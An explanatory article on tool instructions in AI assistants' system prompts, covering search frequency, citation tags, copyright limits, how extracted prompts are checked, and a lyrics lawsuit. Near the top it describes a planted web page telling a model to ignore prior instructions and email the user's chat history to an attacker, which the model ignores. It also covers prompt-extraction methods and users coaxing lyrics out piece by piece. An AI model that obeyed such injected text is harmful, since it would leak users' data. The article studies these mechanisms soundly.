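# Search, coding and image-generation instructions in AI assistants' system prompts

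## What tool instructions are and how outsiders know them

An AI assistant such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini combines a language model, which only produces text, with tools. Tools are functions outside the model that it can call, such as a web search, a file editor or an image generator. Before a conversation begins, the company that operates the assistant gives the model a text called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. Much of that text covers the tools, including when to search the web, how much of a source to quote, how to change a file of code and how to reword a request for a picture. These passages, together with the written description that comes with each tool, are the tool instructions.

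People who do not know about tool instructions can easily misread an assistant's behaviour. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts and surveyed 109 users for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, and they warn that users may attribute behaviour to the model when it comes from a choice in the prompt. A reader of a leaked prompt can make the opposite mistake and attribute to the prompt a habit the model would have had anyway. Avoiding both mistakes requires some knowledge of how the instructions reach the model and how much of their text outsiders have.

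### The path of a request

The harness, the program around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model has to work from. The context includes the system prompt, the tool definitions (each tool's name, parameters and description) and the user's message. If a tool would help, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its parameters. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the tool and adds the tool result to the context. The model then writes another call or an answer.

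Neumann and colleagues reproduce a small example from earlier research. The system prompt describes a chatbot with a browser tool and explains how to call it. The user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and the model searches for the score. One of the two results gives the score, 121–105. The other is a web page containing a command to ignore all previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model reports the win and ignores the command, because text from a tool ranks lowest in the order of authority it is meant to follow, below the system prompt and the user.

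Real tasks repeat this loop many times. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, by Linas Valiukas (April 2026), describes a recorded session with Claude Design, Anthropic's product for making web pages and other designs. Building one six-page site took twenty calls to the model, each with the same system prompt.

Instructions can act at four points along this path:

- Whether to call a tool. In the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) examined in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Anthropic reserved web search for real-time data, fast-changing topics and facts too recent for the model's training. xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, added a rule of this sort in July 2025. Grok 4, when users asked for its surname, had searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", so the company ruled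 out searches about the model's own identity, as Willison recorded.
- What to send it. Claude Design has a tool that puts a form of questions before the user, and Anthropic's instructions set a minimum of ten questions. When an assistant rewrites a request for a picture before passing it to an image model, the instructions behind the rewriting act here too.
- How to use the result. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which appears on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the company asks the model to search again if the results were off target, and to answer from the results rather than leave the person to read through logs. Limits on quotation also apply at this point.
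- What to tell the user. Anthropic reminded Claude 4 not to thank the user for search results, since the user had not supplied them. Opus 4.7 may tell a user that it has no access to something only after it has looked through the available tools and found no match.

### Text that a model follows, not code that runs

All of these rules are ordinary sentences, and the model follows them, when it does, because its developer trained it to treat text in that position as binding. A limit on quotations therefore depends on the model's compliance, whereas program code would cut a long quotation short automatically. According to the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (copied in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*), OpenAI fine-tuned its models on conversations made up of messages, each with a role such as developer, user or tool. A later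 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions.

Training of this kind makes models likely to follow instructions but does not guarantee it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an account of the October 2026 revision, quotes OpenAI's concession that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Willison found a small example, limited to one riddle and one model. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7 had told the model to quote every premise of a riddle before answering, to check that the riddle had not been altered. Anthropic dropped this instruction for Claude 4. When Willison restored it and gave Claude Sonnet 4 an altered riddle about a surgeon who is plainly the boy's father, the model still got it wrong until it had several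 more nudges.

Artifacts, Anthropic's name for the small web applications Claude can build, illustrate the difference between text and code. They run in a sealed-off part of the browser where the usual ways of storing data do not work. The program enforces that restriction whatever the model writes, so the prompt's stern warning against browser storage serves only to keep the model from writing applications that will break. Sometimes the prompt describes the program incorrectly. The Claude 4 prompt listed the code libraries that artifacts could load and said no others would work, but Willison had already run artifacts with one that was not on the list, so a model that obeyed the prompt would have turned down a request the software could handle.

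These texts are long. Willison counted 6,471 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) of instructions for the search tool alone in the Claude 4 prompt. Claude Design's prompt had 30,240 characters, or roughly 8,500 tokens, not counting its 55 tool definitions. At that ratio, the unpublished Claude 4 search instructions would be about 23,000 characters long, about twice the 11,714-character average of the nine prompts that Neumann and colleagues took from Anthropic's public pages in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently.

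### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes the most about its chat assistant. Its documentation gives dated versions of what it calls the core system prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, and marks the changes between them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies' safety practices, found prompts for thirteen Claude models there by June 2026. These prompts do not apply to the API, which developers use to access the model from their own programs. The core text includes some tool instructions, such as the Opus 4.7 rules, but Anthropic leaves out the tool definitions, the long blocks on search, citation and files, and the entire prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, which the program assembles from many parts.

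A discovery in September 2026 suggests what the missing blocks can contain. Claude has a tool that lets it end a conversation. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed its use against abusive users after a single warning. The prompt for the next version, Fable 5.1, did not mention the tool, so Anthropic appeared to have withdrawn the rule. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about the tool and got a detailed procedure. According to its answer, the model could end a chat if the user asked and confirmed, or as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. The answer also listed these rules in one of several blocks that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, alongside others for memory, past chats, web search and files.

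This relies on a model's account of its own context, and such accounts can be wrong. Fable 5.1 could in principle have learned the procedure in training. But the layout it described, with the published text first and the tool blocks after it, matches the full copy of the Claude 4 prompt that outsiders obtained in 2025. Willison seems right that Anthropic keeps important parts of the prompt unpublished.

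OpenAI and Google publish less. The Future of Life Institute found no disclosure of the system prompts behind either company's deployed models, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Both companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers include the system prompt in their model reports, but this had not made the prompts public. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, and announced the latest revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec describes intended behaviour in general, so readers can't learn from it what instructions ChatGPT currently receives about its search tool. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec includes a promise that the company will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders who cannot read those messages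 have to trust that OpenAI keeps this promise, or test for it indirectly.

xAI is an odd case. It began posting Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, after two incidents in which, by its account, someone had changed them without authorisation. The collection has since gone stale. The Future of Life Institute dated its last update to December 2025, while the GitHub page of xAI itself, as it stood in September 2026, gave 18 November 2025. Either date leaves most of a year in which Grok's prompts may have changed out of view. The collection had gaps even when it was fresh. In July 2025, when Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts, xAI blamed prompt text that included a line describing the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found no trace of that line in the published history. This may be why Willison, writing in *Changes in the system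 prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes its chat prompts.

Coding agents are assistants that edit and run programs on a developer's computer. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral's Vibe and xAI's Grok Build are open source, so anyone can read their instructions in the code. Anthropic's Claude Code is closed source.

### How far to trust an unofficial copy

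Open code is the best evidence for studying tool instructions because it contains both the words and the conditions under which the program adds them. When OpenAI gave Codex a feature for pursuing a goal over many rounds of work, in April 2026, readers of the code could find the text files containing the instructions and see that the program inserts them at the end of a turn. The source code of Claude Code, a closed product, leaked by accident in 2026 and provides the same kind of evidence, but only for one version. Codex's public code is updated along with the product.

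A company vouches for a prompt it publishes, but the prompt covers only what the company chose to include. Valiukas saved the data that passed between a browser and Anthropic's servers during the Claude Design session, and so had the exact prompt and tool definitions without relying on the model's account of them. The recording also showed what the tools did, which a prompt cannot show. The finished site used seventeen photographs from the image library Unsplash, but the recording contained no image search. The model had written the web addresses itself, apparently from memory of its training data, and sixteen of the seventeen worked. Valiukas cautions that this was one session on one account, and that other users or requests might trigger mechanisms that did not appear in it.

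Most of what the public knows about hidden prompts comes from a weaker source, extracted prompts, which are instructions that a model has recited to an outsider. Of the 202 prompts for general-purpose products that Neumann and colleagues collected, 32 came from official channels and 170 from community collections. The researchers compared prompts from open-source products with the actual code where they could, but closed products have no public code to compare with.

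There are still decent reasons to believe many of these copies. A model that invents a system prompt should word it differently on each attempt, so getting the same text repeatedly suggests that the model is copying from its context. Willison relied on this in July 2025, when several different attempts to extract the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, in which the assistant acts as a tutor, returned the same result. Copies can also be checked against published text. The extracted Claude 4 prompt opens with the material Anthropic had published, which makes it more likely that the rest is faithful too. Sometimes the model's behaviour also fits the extracted text. In August 2025 Willison noticed that GPT-5 could give the current date even when developers reached it through the API and supplied no date. A text that someone else had extracted from the same model began with the date and set a default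 level of detail of 3 out of 10. When Willison asked the model about that setting, it also answered about 3. OpenAI had not documented any of this, and Willison described the extracted text only as probably accurate.

Repetition shows that a text exists somewhere, but not where. In 2025 an outsider obtained from Claude Opus 4.5 a document of about 14,000 tokens on the model's character and values. Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic, but it was not a system prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had used the document in training, and the model was reproducing it from its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Someone with only the recited text could easily have mistaken it for hidden instructions. A search tool can also mislead outsiders about a text's source. When users got Grok 4 Heavy, the expensive version of Grok 4, to produce what looked like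 its prompt, Willison noted that it might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. In its report on a supposed GPT-5 prompt, Dataconomy raises the possibility that somebody spread the text on purpose.

Even a perfect copy captures only one context, and much of the text that assistants receive is conditional. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 names six reminders that the company may insert into a conversation, some of them when a classifier (a separate program) flags the user's message. The prompt doesn't give the reminders' wording, and an extraction from a harmless chat would probably miss them. Claude can also hold tools in reserve and look them up only when it needs them, so the list of 23 tools that Willison obtained from the Claude chat app in April 2026 may well omit those in reserve at the time. Users can switch web search, memory, file creation and other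 features on and off, so two people using the same model at the same time may have different prompts.

Companies also change prompts without changing the model. Anthropic revised Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt in January 2026, three months after release. During its troubles with Grok, xAI made several changes between 9 and 15 July 2025. It removed a line on politically incorrect claims, put a reworded version back, deleted a passage on humour and vulgarity, and told the model to form its views independently of Elon Musk and the company. A prompt extracted early that week would have been out of date within days.

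## When to search the web and how to cite what comes back

Anthropic does not publish the blocks of the system prompt that contain Claude's search rules, so readers have to rely mostly on extracted prompts. The rules cover whether Claude answers from memory or searches the web, how many tool calls it makes before answering, and how it attributes what it finds. Anthropic rewrote the rules on when and how much to search several times between early 2025 and September 2026. It steadily strengthened the instructions to search and eventually stopped specifying how much searching Claude should do.

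### From a question to a number of searches

In the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, which Willison quotes at length, Anthropic listed the types of question for which Claude should never search. The list covered coding help (a loop in Python), explanations of a concept (special relativity, put simply), history (the signing of the US Constitution, the origin of the Bloody Mary) and small talk. It also included current events, with a request for the latest news as the example. That entry looks like a mistake, because elsewhere in the same block Anthropic told Claude to search immediately on time-sensitive topics. *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* (2025), an extracted copy dated 24 November 2025, has much the same list without current events.

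Claude was also supposed to answer from memory when asked about stable facts outside the list. When it was unclear whether a question needed a search, Anthropic wanted Claude to answer and then offer to search.

Anthropic told Claude to use between 2 and 20 tool calls for research questions, and suggested 2 to 4 for a simple comparison, 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources, and 10 or more for a report or a detailed strategy. Claude had to make at least five calls if a complex question contained "deep dive", "comprehensive", "evaluate", "make a report" or one of a few similar terms. Opening a web page or looking through the user's Google Drive counted as a tool call, just as a search did. For a prediction of the Federal Reserve's next interest rate decision, Anthropic suggested about five searches and one page fetch. For a broad question about the revenues of NASDAQ 100 companies and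 how the user's own company compared, it suggested 15 to 20 calls across the web and internal files.

Another of Anthropic's examples, a comparison of mortgage rates at the major banks, shows how wording changes the number of calls. Suppose the user writes "Compare mortgage rates at the major banks." Rates change, so Claude can't rely on memory. The request is a simple comparison, so it gets two to four calls. Claude might use one call to search and a second to open a page that lists several banks' rates, then answer.

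Now suppose the user writes "Do a deep dive on mortgage rates at the major banks." The user may need the same facts, and Claude may have them after the same two calls. But "deep dive" sets a minimum of five calls, so Claude has to make at least three more. It could open each bank's page or search for forecasts the user never asked for. If the user instead asks "What is a mortgage rate?", Claude doesn't search, because the question asks for an explanation of a concept.

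Anthropic told Claude to treat "our" and "my" as signs that the answer might be in the user's company files. It also told Claude to make at least three tool calls for a question that needed both those files and the web.

Alex Albert of Anthropic, whom Willison quoted in May 2025, also described the general idea when he announced that Claude would now adjust the depth of its searching to the question. The exact numbers come only from the extracted text, and checking whether Claude 4 kept to them would require counting its calls over many conversations.

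### From asking permission to searching when in doubt

*Claude Web Search Tool Instructions*, an undated copy on a site that collects prompts, contains rules that predate the scaling rules. They allowed Claude to search only if the user explicitly asked, and then only once per response. In one example, a user asks who won the 2023 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize. In the approved answer, Claude gives its best guess, expresses some doubt and offers to search. In another example, the user asks Claude to look up the coffee-brewing technique that won the previous month's World Barista Championship. In the approved response, Claude searches once, reports that the results do not cover the winner, and asks whether to try a different query. In the response marked as bad, Claude searches three times and finds the answer.

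The copy's origin is unclear, but its rules probably belong to a model older than Claude 4. In one example, Claude gives October 2024 as the end of its training data, whereas the Claude 4 prompt gave January 2025.

Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, quotes a line from the Claude 3.7 prompt telling the model to answer most questions from its own knowledge, and to offer a search rather than run one when it might help but the need was not extremely obvious. Breunig's summary, that the old Claude asked permission and the new one doesn't hesitate, slightly overstates the change. Under the quoted line, the offer was only for unclear cases, which suggests that Claude 3.7 could already search unprompted in obvious ones, and Claude 4 still offered to search when it was unsure.

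The rule for doubtful cases is the easiest to trace across versions. In the undated text, Claude does not search when unsure, but mentions that it could. Claude 4 answers from memory and offers to search. In the November 2025 text for Opus 4.5, Claude searches when in doubt, and Anthropic discourages replies that only offer to search.

By then Anthropic had also moved away from sorting by topic. *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* mainly tests whether the fact could have changed since training. Claude should search for what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done lately, but not for who he is. It should not search for George Washington, whose status will not have changed. It must search for the chairman of the Dodgers baseball team, the Social Security retirement age and the California Secretary of State. These facts rarely change, but a model cannot tell from its training data whether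 one has changed since it was trained.

This version also replaced the trigger words with a scale of one call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research or comparisons, with a suggestion to use Anthropic's separate Research feature for tasks needing twenty or more. The number of calls for either wording of the mortgage question now depends on how hard Claude judges the task to be, and "deep dive" is only a hint about what the user wants.

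Long prompts assembled from separate blocks can contain contradictions, and this one does. The block on files and code includes an example question about the top video game companies by net worth, which Anthropic's note classes as a knowledge question that needs no tools. Under the test in the search block, the same question needs a search because net worth changes all the time. The note presumably refers only to file tools, but the model receives both passages in one context and has to resolve the contradiction itself.

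OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's search instructions, so there is no official text to compare with these. Breunig interprets the change in Claude 4 as an attempt to catch up, since search was also central to ChatGPT by 2025, and guesses that users were increasingly asking Claude questions they used to ask Google. Both are plausible accounts of Anthropic's motives, but neither is evidence of what ChatGPT's prompt contains.

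### The search_first section

The strictest version dates from April 2026. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an annotated comparison of two extracted prompts, shows a new section called search_first at the top of the behaviour rules. It requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present, such as who holds a post, what a product costs or whether a law still applies. Anthropic adds that Claude must search even when it is confident of the answer. This is because an outdated fact is as familiar to the model as a current one. Opus 4.7's reliable knowledge ended in January 2026, so it could not tell from memory that a price had changed in March.

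None of this is in the prompt Anthropic publishes. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's documentation page for the model, gives the English text of three versions, dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November, and none of them includes search_first. The section therefore relies on extracted copies, although more than one of them has the same paragraph.

There is decent evidence that the copy is genuine. It also contains a short section called default_stance, which says to decline requests only when there is a specific risk of serious harm. The published version of 16 April lacks this section, but the October and November versions include it word for word. If the copy went online in April, as its dates suggest, whoever made it had this wording six months before Anthropic added it to its published Opus 4.7 prompt.

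The most likely explanation for the gap is that Anthropic inserts search_first only when the user has web search switched on. The published text reads as if it were written for users with search off. Claude gives its latest information about an officeholder, for example, warns that it may be out of date and suggests turning on search. Similarly, when asked about message limits, Claude says it doesn't know and points to the support site in the published April version, but searches Anthropic's documentation and answers in the extracted one. Someone who read only the official page would conclude that Anthropic wants Claude to hedge about current facts, when for many users it apparently wants Claude to look them up.

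The earlier of the two prompts compared belongs to Sonnet 4.6, a different and smaller model than Opus 4.7. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.6's prompt already had the section. If Opus 4.7 searches more than Sonnet 4.6, differences between the models could also be a cause, not just the prompt text.

Other passages from the same months also encourage tool use. Willison noted a new rule in the published April prompt that Claude should use a tool that could resolve an ambiguity before asking the person. In the extracted copy, Anthropic gives a reason when discussing searches of a user's past chats: "An unnecessary search is cheap; a missed one costs the person real effort." This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in the undated early rules, which treated a second unrequested search as an imposition on the user.

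By October 2026 Anthropic had also published one case in which Claude may not answer from memory. If someone asks about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine and search is available, Claude finds the product's label and confirms it against an official copy. If search is unavailable or Claude can't find the label, it gives no number and refers the person to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

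### Dropping the numbers

Anthropic's system prompts gave a scale for the number of tool calls (one, three to five, or five to ten) through Claude Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole paragraph containing that scale with an instruction to use "as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more."

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the two passages and offers two explanations. Newer models may follow instructions so literally that they treat a suggested number of searches as a quota. Or Anthropic may have trained the model so heavily on this task that it no longer needs the numbers. In support of the first explanation, Breunig mentions a reviewer, Mike Taylor, whose instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted a good part of them, after which the results improved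 a lot. This is one person's experience with a different task, so it makes the first explanation plausible but is only weak evidence for it.

If the numbers acted as quotas, the text had been controlling the model too tightly, and deleting it should change how often Fable 5.1 searches. If training had already made the text unnecessary, deleting it should change very little. Someone with API access could test this by giving Fable 5.1 a search tool and counting its calls on a fixed set of questions, with and without the old paragraph.

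Users of Fable 5.1 can no longer work out the expected number of searches from the prompt. Claude 4's prompt gave a range of searches for each wording of the mortgage question, but the number now depends on what the model learned in training about how much research is enough.

### How Claude attaches a citation

Claude receives search results as numbered documents, each divided into numbered sentences. The numbering seems to start at zero, since one of Anthropic's examples cites document 0. In its answer, Claude wraps each claim that comes from the results in a pair of tags and puts the numbers of the supporting sentences in the opening tag. The interface hides the tags and shows the user a link to the page. The rules in the November 2025 copy let Claude cite a single sentence, a run of adjacent sentences or several separate passages.

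Suppose sentence 7 of document 3, a news story, reports that a bank raised its 30-year mortgage rate on Monday, and sentence 8 gives the new rate as 6.4 per cent. If Claude writes that the bank raised its 30-year rate to 6.4 per cent on Monday, it should cite both sentences, because one gives the day and the other gives the figure. The correct index is 3-7:8, meaning document 3, sentences 7 to 8. If the figure had come from sentence 2 of document 5 instead, the index would be 3-7,5-2, with a comma separating the two places. The user sees only the link or links, not the index.

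Anthropic asks Claude to cite the fewest sentences needed to support a claim, and to cite nothing if the search results contain nothing relevant. Some documents come with background material, which Claude should consider but must not cite.

An advantage of citing numbered sentences is that the model never has to write a web address. The address comes from the search result, so Claude can't make up a page, though it can still point to the wrong one. In the recorded Claude Design session, the model wrote the addresses of its photographs from memory, and one in seventeen did not work.

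Anthropic's prompt requires a tag on every specific claim taken from search results, but it depends on the model to follow this rule, and Anthropic's own examples are inconsistent. In the sample answers on the level of the S&P 500, the chairman of the Dodgers and the Social Security retirement age, Claude searches and then states the fact without a tag. In a sample answer about fisheries, which Anthropic labels correct, the first claim has a tag but the next, taken from the same article, does not. Models tend to imitate examples, so a missing citation in a real answer may result from the examples in the prompt.

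The same sample breaks a second rule, in the citation block, where Anthropic forbids quoted text inside the tags and asks Claude to reword even short phrases. The fisheries answer has a quoted phrase inside a tag, which is approved in the accompanying note because it is under the fifteen-word limit on quotations. Apparently no one fully reconciled the attribution rules with the copyright rules before giving both to the model.

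### What a citation proves

A link in Claude's answer means that the search returned that page and the model pointed to a passage in it, but not that the passage supports the claim. The instructions don't describe a check for this, and if the model gives the wrong number for a passage, the link looks just like a correct one.

Two of the rules may even make mismatches more likely. The first requires Claude to reword its sources. In Anthropic's example, a source's description of a film as a delight and a revelation becomes a statement that the reviewer praised it enthusiastically. That rewording is fair, but each rewording can change the meaning, and a reader who opens the page can't find the passage by searching for Claude's words. The second rule requires Claude to cite as few sentences as possible. If sentence 9 of the bank story limits the new rate to borrowers with a large deposit, an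 index of 3-7:8 still supports what Claude wrote, but a reader who checks only those two sentences will miss the condition.

A citation also doesn't prove that the claim came from the passage. In the Social Security example, the answer is a full retirement age of 67 for people born in 1960 or later, a fact that very probably appeared many times in the model's training data. If the model searches and cites a page that agrees, the citation is accurate and useful, but the model might have written the sentence from memory and then picked a result that matched. The tag looks the same either way. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to verify the fact, but it matters a good deal to anyone who treats the links as a record of how Claude reached its answer.

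The page can also be wrong. Anthropic tells Claude generally to believe search results, even surprising ones such as the unexpected death of a public figure, because a model that relied on its memory over the news would reject real changes since its training. Anthropic asks for more scepticism on subjects that attract conspiracy theories and on product recommendations, where websites compete to rank highly. If results conflict, Claude should search again. These rules are sensible, but Claude could still repeat a false report on an ordinary subject and cite it correctly.

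The pages Claude cites depend first on the search engine, which returns its ten highest-ranked results. Anthropic does not name the engine in the search rules, though a label in the extracted tool definition refers to Brave. Claude influences the ranking only through its queries, which Anthropic wants kept to one to six words. Claude should favour original sources such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites over pages that repeat them, lead with recent material, and skip forums unless they are specifically relevant. It must not use extremist or other harmful sources. The search block has no list of preferred publishers and no scoring formula, so trade press claims that Claude picks its links by a more detailed method are unproven without evidence from outside the prompt.

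The prompts contain rules but no error rates, so how often Claude's citations go wrong has to be measured. Asking several assistants the same questions could rank them, but it would not show how much of the difference came from their instructions, because the assistants also differ in model and search engine. To isolate the instructions, a researcher would have to hold the model and the search results fixed, vary only the citation rules, and have people judge whether each cited sentence supports its claim. The rewording rule would be a good first rule to vary, because Anthropic could relax it without changing anything else.

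## Copyright limits on quotations, lyrics and drawings

The search block that covers citation also limits how much of a page Claude may repeat. Anthropic states these limits more often and more forcefully than almost anything else in the block. In September 2026, a few days after two more music publishers sued the company, it added a version of the limits to its published prompt and extended that version to drawings.

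### What Claude 4 could repeat

Willison quotes the rules from the extracted Claude 4 prompt of May 2025:

- **Quotations.** An answer could contain one quotation at most. It had to be shorter than fifteen words, with quotation marks and a citation.
- **Lyrics.** Claude could not reproduce song lyrics exactly, approximately or in code, even if a search had just returned them. It was to offer facts about the song instead.
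- **Summaries.** Claude could not write a long "displacive" summary, meaning one that could replace the original. It also could not piece a protected text together from several sources.
- **Fair use.** This is the doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Claude could define it in general terms but could not judge whether a particular case qualified.
- **Accusations.** If a user accused Claude of infringement, it could not apologise or admit to it.

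Anthropic justifies the last two rules by saying that Claude is not a lawyer. That explains why Claude shouldn't rule on fair use, but not why it can't apologise. The ban on apologies probably protects Anthropic, since a chat in which Claude admits to infringement could be used against the company in court.

The block sets limits of fifteen words for a quotation, twenty for a chunk of text from the search results, and thirty for a summary. The twenty-word rule seems redundant, because any chunk that long also breaks the fifteen-word rule. It is unclear whether a quotation of exactly fifteen words is allowed, since one passage requires fewer than fifteen and another only forbids more than fifteen. Anthropic also bans copyrighted material outright, "even if quoted from a search result", immediately before the rule that permits one quotation.

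To follow a word limit on quotations, the model has to count words, which earlier models did badly. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7 told the model to number every word when a user asked for a count, which Willison took as a workaround for a known weakness. Newer models may count better, but a quotation that runs slightly over the limit, at sixteen words, may still result from miscounting rather than from ignoring the limit.

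### One news story, five answers

Suppose a search returns this invented story, which is 58 words long:

> The Harwick bridge will close for eleven months from 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its main supports. The council expects repairs to cost £14 million. "We knew about the cracks in 2022 and we should have acted then," said the council's chief engineer, Maria Oduya. Buses will take a forty-minute detour through Selby Road.

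The user asks what is happening to the bridge. Under the Claude 4 rules, five possible answers fare as follows:

| What Claude writes | Result |
|---|---|
| In 24 words of its own: the bridge closes for eleven months, and the council knew about the damage | Allowed |
| The same, plus the engineer's 13-word sentence in quotation marks | Allowed |
| The same again, plus the phrase "a forty-minute detour" in quotation marks | Forbidden, because it is a second quotation |
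| The story's 21-word opening sentence in quotation marks | Forbidden, because it is too long |
| All four sentences retold in 45 new words | Forbidden, because it could replace the story |

The last answer copies none of the story's wording. Copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so such a retelling would rarely infringe. But a user who reads it has little reason to visit the newspaper's site, so in this case Anthropic's rule protects the publisher's traffic more than its copyright.

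The limit of one quotation applied to the whole answer, however many sources it used. If the user had asked how five newspapers covered the closure, Claude could have quoted only one of them.

### Hard limits and a self-check

Anthropic later loosened that rule and tightened others. An unofficial copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 2026, lists three "hard limits": Claude must keep quotations under fifteen words, may quote each source only once, and may not reproduce any lyric, poem or article paragraph, however short. The copy also gives copyright precedence over the user's wishes and everything else except safety.

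Anthropic also counts fragments as quotations. If Claude takes the word "mesmerizing" and a five-word phrase from the same CNN report, it has quoted the report twice and broken the rule of one quotation per source. In the bridge example, Claude still could not quote the detour phrase, but it could quote a second newspaper.

The prompt then lists questions for Claude to ask itself before it uses any text from search results. Could it paraphrase instead? Is the quotation too long, or is it a lyric or a poem? Has it already quoted this source? Is it copying the original's phrasing or following its structure? Could the answer replace reading the original? A model writes its answer piece by piece and can't take back earlier text, so these questions help only if Claude considers them first, which it can do in the reasoning it writes before an answer.

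The threshold for a summary that replaces its source fell from thirty words to fifteen. Yet Anthropic allows two or three sentences of paraphrase per source in research answers, and two sentences nearly always exceed fifteen words. The 24-word answer about the bridge may or may not be allowed, depending on whether Claude thinks it replaces the story.

The limits are easier to understand from Anthropic's examples than from the numbers. In one, a user asks for the paragraphs of a news article that report a chief executive's promises to Congress. Claude quotes eight words, a vow never to sell user data, and paraphrases the rest. Anthropic's note explains that the exact wording of sworn testimony has legal significance. Another example shows that Claude is also expected to check text that comes from the user. The user asks for a song in the style of the singer Addison Rae and supplies a chorus.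 Claude searches for the chorus, finds that it belongs to an existing song, and offers to write something original.

### Fable 5.1 and the blue hedgehog

Until September 2026, these rules were known only from extracted prompts. The refusals section of Anthropic's published April prompt for Opus 4.7 does not mention lyrics. Elsewhere in that prompt, Anthropic names six reminders, including an "ip_reminder", presumably about intellectual property.

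The published core prompt for Fable 5.1 has a long section on copyright, which Willison found by comparing the prompt with Fable 5's. Because the section is in the core prompt, it applies even when search is off, so it also covers songs memorized in training.

Claude may not reproduce any part of a song lyric, a poem, or a passage from a book or article. Anthropic mentions last lines, choruses, melodies written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and claims to have written. After one refusal, Claude must refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work instead. Anthropic seems to have written these rules because users tried to get a song out of Claude in small pieces. The rules could also inconvenience songwriters who want help with their own songs if Claude recognises the lyrics, because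 it cannot check who wrote them.

Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Claude must judge a work's date from its own knowledge, not from what the user says, and refuse if it isn't sure. The cutoff is slightly stricter than US law. Copyright in American works of that period lasts 95 years from publication, so works from 1929 and 1930 were also free to copy by 2026. The instructions also bar passages from books but exempt only lyrics and poems, so read literally, they let Claude recite a Keats ode but not the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, and Claude may well quote the novel anyway.

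The second half of the section covers pictures that Claude draws with code, from vector graphics to ASCII art. Claude may not copy a particular artwork, album cover, poster, logo or product design, or draw a known character, even in a new pose or different colours. It must judge a request by what the finished picture would show, even if the request doesn't name the character.

Anthropic illustrates this with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a blue hedgehog that runs very fast. In the approved answer, Claude identifies the hedgehog as Sonic, declines to draw him, and instead offers a grinning axolotl on a skateboard, with a comet's tail and confetti. Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request. The model gave the same refusal and offered the same axolotl, but changed "grinding" to "blazing" and asked for the boy's name and age. Willison thought the drawing was not very good.

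A model is unlikely to produce that axolotl by chance, so the test is strong evidence that the wording came from the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model applies the rule, because Willison used the one request for which Anthropic had supplied the answer, and the model could have copied that answer. A description of some other famous character would be a better test.

### The music publishers' suits

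Concord Music Group, Universal's publishing companies and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 500 songs (later 499). They objected to Anthropic using the lyrics in training and to Claude giving them to users.

The two sides settled part of the dispute in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved that January. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing "guardrails" against infringing output and to apply them consistently to future models and products. It may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers notice lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing whether it will fix the problem. Anthropic did not admit liability, and the agreement doesn't set a word limit or settle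 whether Anthropic may train on lyrics.

The agreement doesn't describe the guardrails, but they must include more than the system prompt, because they cover Anthropic's models and products generally and the published prompts do not apply to the API. In October 2025, the judge let the publishers' claims about users' infringement proceed. The publishers had alleged, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*, that the guardrails detected requests for lyrics and notified Anthropic each time. Instructions in a prompt can't send notifications, so if the allegation is right, separate software was checking the conversations.

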